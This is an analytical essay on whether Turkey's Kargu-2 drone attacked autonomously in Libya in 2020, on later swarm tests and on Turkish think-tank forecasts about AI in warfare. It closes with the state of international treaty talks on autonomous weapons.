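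That "know" is too strong. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, was more careful in *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. If the Kargu-2 could carry out every step of a strike and tell many kinds of target apart, as the manufacturer claimed, it would meet most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. If it only locked onto objects in its video and followed them, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. UNIDIR thought the Kargu-2 probably fell somewhere between the two, and gave little weight to marketing claims about artificial intelligence.

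Turkey's procurement chief, İsmail Demir, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked autonomously but added that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field", according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. In English this could mean that the weapon already had the capability or that Turkish engineers could provide it. Either way, his denial was about how Turkey uses its weapons, not what they can do. STM's denial seems to have been limited in the same way. The headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* goes further than the story, in which the company denies that the drone attacked autonomously in Libya.

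### Did it attack alone?

The accounts that shaped this dispute contain no direct evidence of whether the Kargu-2 attacked autonomously. The Panel's passage suggests that it did, and Kallenborn told The Verge that the report "heavily implies" the use of machine learning in the attack. In his own article, he wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of an AI-based autonomous weapon being used to kill, in a sentence quoted by WRVO (2021). Jack McDonald, who lectures on war at King's College London, was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it difficult to attribute any death to one weapon.

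STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the drone strikes, according to the EurAsian Times. Demir said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and engage only targets they have identified with complete certainty. Al-Monitor's military sources also said that operators had made each decision to strike.

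All of these people had an interest in the answer, and none is known to have offered flight logs or named an operator. Their accounts also differ slightly. The military sources said the drones flew to the target area autonomously, while Demir said a person controlled the navigation too, though he may only have meant that someone was supervising.

A bigger problem is that Demir was describing the procedures of the Turkish Armed Forces, while the Panel attributed the offensive to forces allied with the Tripoli government and advised by Turkish officers. If Libyans operated the Kargu-2s, Turkish rules for giving the final order might not have applied. Güleryüz could explain how STM meant soldiers to use the weapon, but the company would not necessarily know which mode they had chosen on a given day.

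The accounts put the Kargu-2 in different places on the scale that Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir used:

| Account | The person's part | Place on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir, 2018 | Controls the drone remotely and picks the target, which the drone then follows | In the loop |
| Military sources in Al-Monitor | Decides on the strike after the drone has flown itself to the area | In the loop |
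| Güleryüz, in the EurAsian Times | Presses a button to attack and can cancel | In the loop |
| Demir, in TurDef | Gives the final order and controls navigation | In the loop |
| The United Nations Panel, if "find" means choosing a target | Programs and launches the drone | Out of the loop |
| The simpler possibility raised by UNIDIR | Unclear: the drone locks onto an object and tracks it | In the loop if a person picked the object, otherwise out |

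No account clearly describes the Kargu-2 as a human-on-the-loop weapon, meaning one that attacks by default while a supervisor watches and can stop it. Güleryüz describes a cancel button, but in his account the attack doesn't begin until the operator has pressed another button.

A search in Turkish found no comment by Kasapoğlu or EDAM on the Panel's finding, but they may have commented in English.

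### Why nobody could check

UNIDIR's main point was that people on the ground during the attack could not have verified whether an operator was connected to the drones, because "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one". Kallenborn likewise told The Verge that autonomy is a matter of programming and that a Kargu-2 looks identical in either mode.

Wreckage may not help much, and UNIDIR warned that even opening up an intact weapon won't always show what it can do. The Libyan or Turkish forces that used the weapon would hold any records from the control station, and they have little reason to release anything that might show a breach of the laws of war.

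UNIDIR also questioned how useful the label is, because the people who launched the drones had still "programmed" them for the mission, which is a form of human control. It argued that states shouldn't spend time deciding whether this weapon was truly autonomous, because many more will be just as hard to classify. It was more worried about reliability. It expected such drones to make mistakes constantly in the confusion of a battlefield retreat, and the first users to be forces that didn't mind those mistakes.

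Any claim of a "first" would be weak, because the Panel's own tables list an Israeli Harpy among the weapons sent to the government side. The Panel identified it on 6 April 2020 without naming the state responsible. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir had used the Harpy, an anti-radar weapon, as their example of a human out of the loop. If a weapon only has to pick its own target to count as autonomous, then autonomous weapons are decades old, since Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s.

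The Kargu-2 would be new because of the type of target it attacks. Kallenborn said a Harpy homes in on powerful radars, which a child walking down the street doesn't carry. Software that recognises people in a camera image could mistake the same child for a soldier. He added that small changes to an image can mislead such software, and that nobody knew how often this would happen in real use.

Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the argument over the first death was a distraction. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asked whether the weapon could be used in compliance with the law of armed conflict. A commander could avoid most of the risk to civilians by sending it only where none were expected. Retreating troops are a harder case because some will be wounded or trying to surrender. The law forbids attacking these soldiers, but a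 camera may not recognise that a man is unconscious or has internal injuries. Nasu wrote that using a weapon known to be incapable of sparing such people may amount to an order to give no quarter, a long-established war crime. He did not accuse anyone in Libya of this.

Nasu saw no gap in accountability, because commanders answer for every weapon they use. A writer in Small Wars Journal (2026) agrees that commanders remain legally responsible, but finds it less clear in practice whether the commander, the manufacturer or the engineers should answer when the software has chosen the target. The decisions made in Libya cannot be judged, because nobody outside the forces involved knows who operated the drones or in which mode.

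### What the later tests add

STM's newer evidence concerns the weapon, not the events of 2020. In the January 2026 test, one operator controlled 20 Kargus. Prus reports in *STM conducts Türkiye's first live-ammunition swarm UAV test* that they flew to the area by themselves, split into groups for three targets and attacked together "on a single command". In May 2026, another 20 attacked with live warheads at night during EFES-2026, a large Turkish military exercise. STM (2026) reported that the drones detected and classified targets by themselves. Güleryüz, who had stressed the operator's button after the UN report, praised the "fully autonomous destruction of targets".

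This may not be the reversal it sounds like, because STM also wrote that the drones struck "designated" targets, which suggests that people had chosen them beforehand. The company also uses "autonomous" loosely. In a 2025 press release about a Kargu that homes in on radio signals, STM quoted Güleryüz calling it "fully autonomous" and, a few sentences later, describing its attack as "under operator control". If STM can use both phrases for the same strike, its 2020 brochures are weak evidence that the Kargu-2 could choose its own targets then.

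The scale also suits the swarm poorly because it was made for one operator and one weapon. A person who gives one command to 20 drones has approved the attack as a whole. But in the 2025 video, the swarm itself sent three drones with armour-piercing warheads to the vehicle and three with anti-personnel warheads to the people. Whether the operator was in the loop depends on whether the group or each person in it counts as the target.

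## Forecasts and advice on artificial intelligence in war

In 2018, Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir predicted something close to one soldier commanding 20 Kargus. They expected artificial intelligence to transform war in the 2020s and 2030s, and thought armies would want it because combat was getting faster, remote control took up satellite capacity, crews were large, and no major power wanted to fall behind its rivals. They noted that China aimed to build a $150 billion AI industry by 2030.

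### Why armies want more autonomy

Crew numbers are the most concrete part of the argument. Besides the estimate of 180 people to operate a Reaper, the study quotes an American official who called unmanned aircraft "the number one manning problem" in the US Air Force. The air force still relied on them increasingly, and their share of the weapons it released in Afghanistan rose from 5 percent in 2011 to 61 percent in early 2016.

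More autonomy would make drones less dependent on the link to their operators. The study also cites advisers to NATO who warned that every person added to a decision adds delay.

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir treat these pressures as one trend, but the pressures call for different kinds of autonomy. Many of the people who support a Reaper are mechanics and image analysts, and a drone that chose its own targets would still need most of them. Software that flies the aircraft and sorts its video saves more staff. The study's example is Project Maven, in which the US Department of Defense used Google's TensorFlow software to help analysts find and classify objects in drone footage, but not to fire weapons.

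The only reasons to let a machine attack without human approval are a need for speed or a broken communications link, and speed matters most in defence against incoming missiles. An army could get much of the staff savings that autonomy offers and still have a person approve attacks.

### The dangers listed in 2018

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir were enthusiastic about autonomy, but they listed many ways it could go wrong. One is "emergent behaviour", which nobody programmed and which arises when parts of the software interact with each other or their surroundings. Swarms depend on this behaviour, and they are hard to predict because testing one drone doesn't show what twenty will do together.

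Many battlefield situations never come up in testing, so a good test record may also lead soldiers to trust a machine where they shouldn't. The study adds that people have less chance to control what the machine does when they have little part in an engagement.

An enemy could also manipulate the data by tampering with the examples from which a system learns, so that it learns to make mistakes. If the enemy can't reach those examples, they could alter the finished system's inputs instead. The study mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fakes and another tries to detect them, so that the fakes steadily improve.

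Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir also worried that leaders would go to war more readily with fewer soldiers at risk. In a much more speculative scenario, they imagined a terrorist cell that spreads genetically engineered germs from small drones, uses AI to model how the germs will disperse, and misleads millions of people online about the attack. Cheap drones would help the cell deliver the germs, but it would still have to make them, which is probably the hardest part.

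These warnings had little influence on the study's advice. Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir wanted researchers to examine the ethical and legal questions, but they didn't propose a test that a weapon must pass before soldiers use it, or name any decision that Turkey should reserve for people.

### What Turkey did with the advice

The study recommended two government strategies. A national AI strategy would help Turkey train experts and turn research into military capability, and a robotic warfare strategy would replace the existing roadmap, which covered only aircraft. Turkey later adopted a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy for 2021 to 2025. According to the 2024 Atlantic Council brief by Kasapoğlu and Özkarasahin, it aimed to increase the number of AI experts, encourage innovation and strengthen international collaboration. This matched the first recommendation, but many other governments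 were writing such strategies too, and nothing shows that EDAM's advice prompted Turkey's.

It is less clear what became of the robotic warfare strategy. The brief describes a broader plan by Turkey's defence procurement agency for 2023 to 2027, with quantum computing, nanotechnology and directed-energy weapons among its priorities, but mentions no separate document on robotic warfare.

Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir also wanted ground robots and drones to work together, which they considered "well within" the industry's existing abilities. They pointed to an Estonian ground vehicle that could launch and recover a small quadcopter. A drone can look over a wall for the vehicle, and the vehicle can carry loads that the drone can't lift. Turkish companies have since moved in this direction. Havelsan, a Turkish defence software company, promotes "digital troops", a concept that links drones with robot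 boats and ground vehicles. Otokar's Alpar, an unmanned ground vehicle, can act as a "mother tank" for smaller ones. Because these are company concepts and products shown at exhibitions, they are stronger evidence of the industry's acceptance of the idea than of the army's ability to fight this way.

The study's most unusual proposal was a research centre at the new National Defence University, where engineers would work with biologists, neuroscientists and specialists in war. The centre would run simulations and war games, and a branch for law and military ethics would study the consequences of the new weapons. The 2024 brief doesn't mention such a centre. The omission is notable because the brief surveys Turkey's military technology and was written by the man who had proposed the centre, but it doesn't prove that Turkey never created one.

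The study also argued that Turkish think tanks were not organised to shape the international debate on autonomous weapons, and recommended that Turkey support a larger "strategic community" that included think tanks. The criticism may have been fair, but EDAM is itself a Turkish think tank and stood to gain from this advice.

Turkey has made less progress in training and keeping skilled workers. In 2018 Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir wanted better research universities and a way to keep the country's best engineers at home. Six years later, the brief reported a shortage of skilled workers and one of the lowest proportions of science and engineering graduates in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also described an industry that was dominated by established companies and unfriendly to start-ups, where low- and medium-technology goods made up more than half of the value produced. This assessment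 is less optimistic than the one in 2018, when Turkey seemed about to lead a revolution.

### "Wars of None" and the war in Ukraine

*Wars of None*, a NATO-funded paper EDAM published in May 2019, extends the argument beyond Turkey. It divides future war into three battlefields: the physical, where people and machines move and fire; the informational, made up of data and the networks that carry it; and the cognitive, made up of what soldiers, leaders and the public perceive and decide. A forged video, for example, may persuade a commander to hold back or make a population panic without destroying anything physical. That month EDAM also reported on a NATO-backed gathering that included a session on AI in strategic communication and information warfare.

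*Wars of None* also holds that an autonomous weapon works as part of a network. Before a drone can attack by itself, people have to collect the images that train its software, describe the targets and decide where to send it. A mistake at any of these stages can kill the wrong person even if the drone works as designed. This usefully corrects the debate about the Kargu-2, which concentrated on whether the drone still had a link to its operator. But it describes the preparation for an attack better than the attack itself, because armies want autonomy partly so that a weapon can keep operating after an enemy has cut it off from the network.

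On 27 and 28 October 2023, EDAM brought together NATO officials, Ukraine's ambassador, foreign analysts and Turkish manufacturers in Istanbul to discuss the war in Ukraine. The published summary, *Emerging Disruptive Technologies (EDT) in Defense*, is more cautious than the 2018 study. It reports that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. It says that drones are "no silver bullets" and that research on stopping them deserves as much priority as research on building them. According to the summary, new technology would strengthen artillery and other old weapons rather than replace them.

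The summary includes some good examples of networked warfare. Ukrainian civilians used a phone app called ePPO to report cruise missiles and Shahed drones, the Iranian-designed loitering munitions that Russia launched at their cities, so that air defences could find them sooner. Delta, a database built partly from crowdsourced reports, produced information that could be used to identify targets. Neither system depends on autonomous weapons, and much of the advantage came from people reporting what they saw by phone and from software that combined their reports.

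Kasapoğlu moderated a session on Turkish systems with a panel from the defence industry. The session's summary recommends that NATO members agree on legal rules for unmanned systems, based on a "human-in-the-loop structure". Support from an industry panel is good news for anyone worried about autonomous weapons, but the summary doesn't define the phrase. On the 2018 study's scale, such a requirement would exclude missile defences and the active protection systems on tanks, which fire by themselves under supervision. The panel is very unlikely to have intended that. A workable rule would need an exception for such defences, and the hard part would be keeping the exception from growing.

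### Kasapoğlu on "hyperwar"

In *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*, a piece for the Atlantic Council, Kasapoğlu (2025) made the bolder forecast that AI would probably take the lead in deciding how forces fight, and perhaps even in planning campaigns. The term "hyperwar" comes from the American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain, who in 2017 described wars in which people make very few of the decisions.

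His evidence supports the narrower claim that AI can help an army find and hit targets, not that it can plan a campaign. Ukraine used software to recognise objects in satellite images and to search social media for Russian troops. Its drone makers retrained publicly available AI models on footage from the war. He also calls the growth of the world's data part of the "very basis" of hyperwar and gives a figure of 180 zettabytes for 2025. Most of that data is unrelated to war, and planners have few examples of whole campaigns from which a machine could learn.

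He acknowledges a large gap between the theory and the war he was observing. He writes that drones had produced a new class of human operators who killed on a massive scale, rather than "autonomous killer robots". Even so, he expects that in the coming decades American and Turkish forces will adopt ways of fighting with people out of the loop.

He also writes that American and Turkish systems "have already reached the human-in-the-loop level", as if this were a step towards autonomy. On the scale he used in 2018, human-in-the-loop is the level with the most human control, and the TB2 was already operating at that level over Afrin.

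Kasapoğlu doesn't repeat the 2023 workshop's call for a human in the loop. His forecast doesn't strictly contradict the workshop, since one can expect something and still want rules against it. He warns that people may struggle to control "servants quicker and more agile than the masters", the kind of problem he had wanted an ethics branch to study in 2018. But his 2025 advice is mainly about staying ahead of rivals, and he recommends that Washington and Ankara work together so that NATO keeps its advantage.

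### The Bayraktar K2 and the economics of mass

In March 2026, Baykar unveiled the K2, a loitering munition that it says can carry a warhead of about 200 kilograms more than 2,000 kilometres. Kasapoğlu explains its importance in *Bayraktar K2*, published by Anadolu Ajansı, where he focuses less on machines that think faster than people and more on cost. His main term is "magazine depth", meaning how many weapons a country can fire, and keep making, before it runs out.

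Kasapoğlu's model is Russia's use of Shaheds. Ukraine had shot down about 44,000 of them, and over the past year had usually stopped more than 80 percent. If the rate had been 80 percent throughout the war, about 11,000 would have got through. He imagines a Turkish attack in which waves of K2s, some of them cheap decoys, exhaust the defences before ballistic and cruise missiles arrive.

Baykar's chief executive, Haluk Bayraktar, says the K2 costs "roughly one-fiftieth of a comparable guided munition". If that is right and only one K2 in ten gets through, each hit uses ten K2s, which together cost a fifth as much as one guided munition. The K2 would be cheaper per hit than a guided munition that never missed, as long as more than one K2 in fifty got through. This is a strong argument for cheap weapons, but the ratio comes from the seller, and Kasapoğlu gives neither the K2's price nor the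 name of the comparable munition.

The attacker's cost advantage may not last. Kasapoğlu reports that Ukraine has developed interceptors that cost less than a Shahed drone and that Saudi Arabia wants to buy Ukrainian systems. If a defender can destroy each drone with something cheaper, a campaign of attrition favours the defender.

There is little evidence about the K2's intelligence. *Türkiye debuts K2 Kamikaze OWA UAV* (Jennings, 2026) reports that five of them flew in the first swarm trials. In October 2026 Baykar said that its drones had shown "autonomous swarm operations and target detection" at a military exercise. Flying in formation and detecting a target do not show that a K2 can reliably choose what to attack.

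Kasapoğlu values autonomy in the K2 mainly because it would help the drone keep working under jamming. Autonomy needn't remove human control over attacks on fixed targets, because an operator can choose a target such as a fuel depot before launch and the K2 can find its way there without a link. But if the target is a convoy that moves while the K2 is in the air, and the link fails, the K2 must either give up the attack or select the target itself. A rule on human control would therefore limit an army's attacks on moving targets a good deal, but have little effect on its attacks on fixed ones.

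EDAM's recent work on AI has moved away from weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Middle Powers* (2024) is about how countries such as Turkey can balance sovereignty, personal liberty and regulation against the benefits of AI. Its premise is that the United States and China have vast resources and can, to some extent, control their own destiny, while middle powers must juggle several aims at once. EDAM was more hopeful in 2018, when it thought a new technology might lift runners-up to the top. Small drones suited a middle power because a family company could build them. The most advanced AI takes far more money and computing power, so Turkey's success with drones is a poor guide to what it can achieve in AI.

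### Would a ban work?

In 2018 Kasapoğlu and Kırdemir doubted that a treaty could stop autonomous weapons. The technology was cheap, increasingly available and "dual-use" (both civilian and military), and extremist groups were eager to have it. The two wrote that even if states agreed on a ban, preventing the development, export and use of these weapons would be a major security challenge.

Later events support much of this. According to the EDAM workshop, Russian civilian enterprises were supplying their defence ministry with about 30,000 small first-person-view drones a month in 2023. An inspector can't count autonomous weapons if a software update can turn an ordinary drone into one, and the dispute over Libya showed how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a drone was operating autonomously.

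But a ban that is hard to enforce can still be worth having. Landmines are cheap too, and armed groups still make their own. Yet most states have joined the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which made it much harder to sell them openly. Less encouragingly, five European states that felt threatened by Russia announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty.

The argument from cheapness also applies less to weapons such as the K2, which only large companies make. Those companies' governments can inspect the factories, license exports and set rules for soldiers. A treaty could therefore do more to control states' largest autonomous weapons than a militia's improvised ones.

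Supporters of a treaty see the speed of change as a reason to act. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to take decisive action would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to military technology. This argument doesn't solve the problem of verification, but neither would doing nothing, and terrorists are no more likely to hold back if states have no rules.

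Turkey has kept its distance from the campaign. In November 2023 it was one of eight states that abstained when a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. The abstention does not show which rules Turkey might accept, but it suits a government whose companies are developing and exporting these systems.

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what should follow years of expert discussions. A dispute over Russia's objection to observers' rights disrupted the start, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support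 of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

That was not enough, because the convention works by consensus and a few states can block a majority. The conference did not agree to negotiate a new protocol. It told the expert group to keep drafting rules until 2028 and left the group to recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Even if the group recommends a binding protocol, states must still negotiate it, and Turkey could decline to join.
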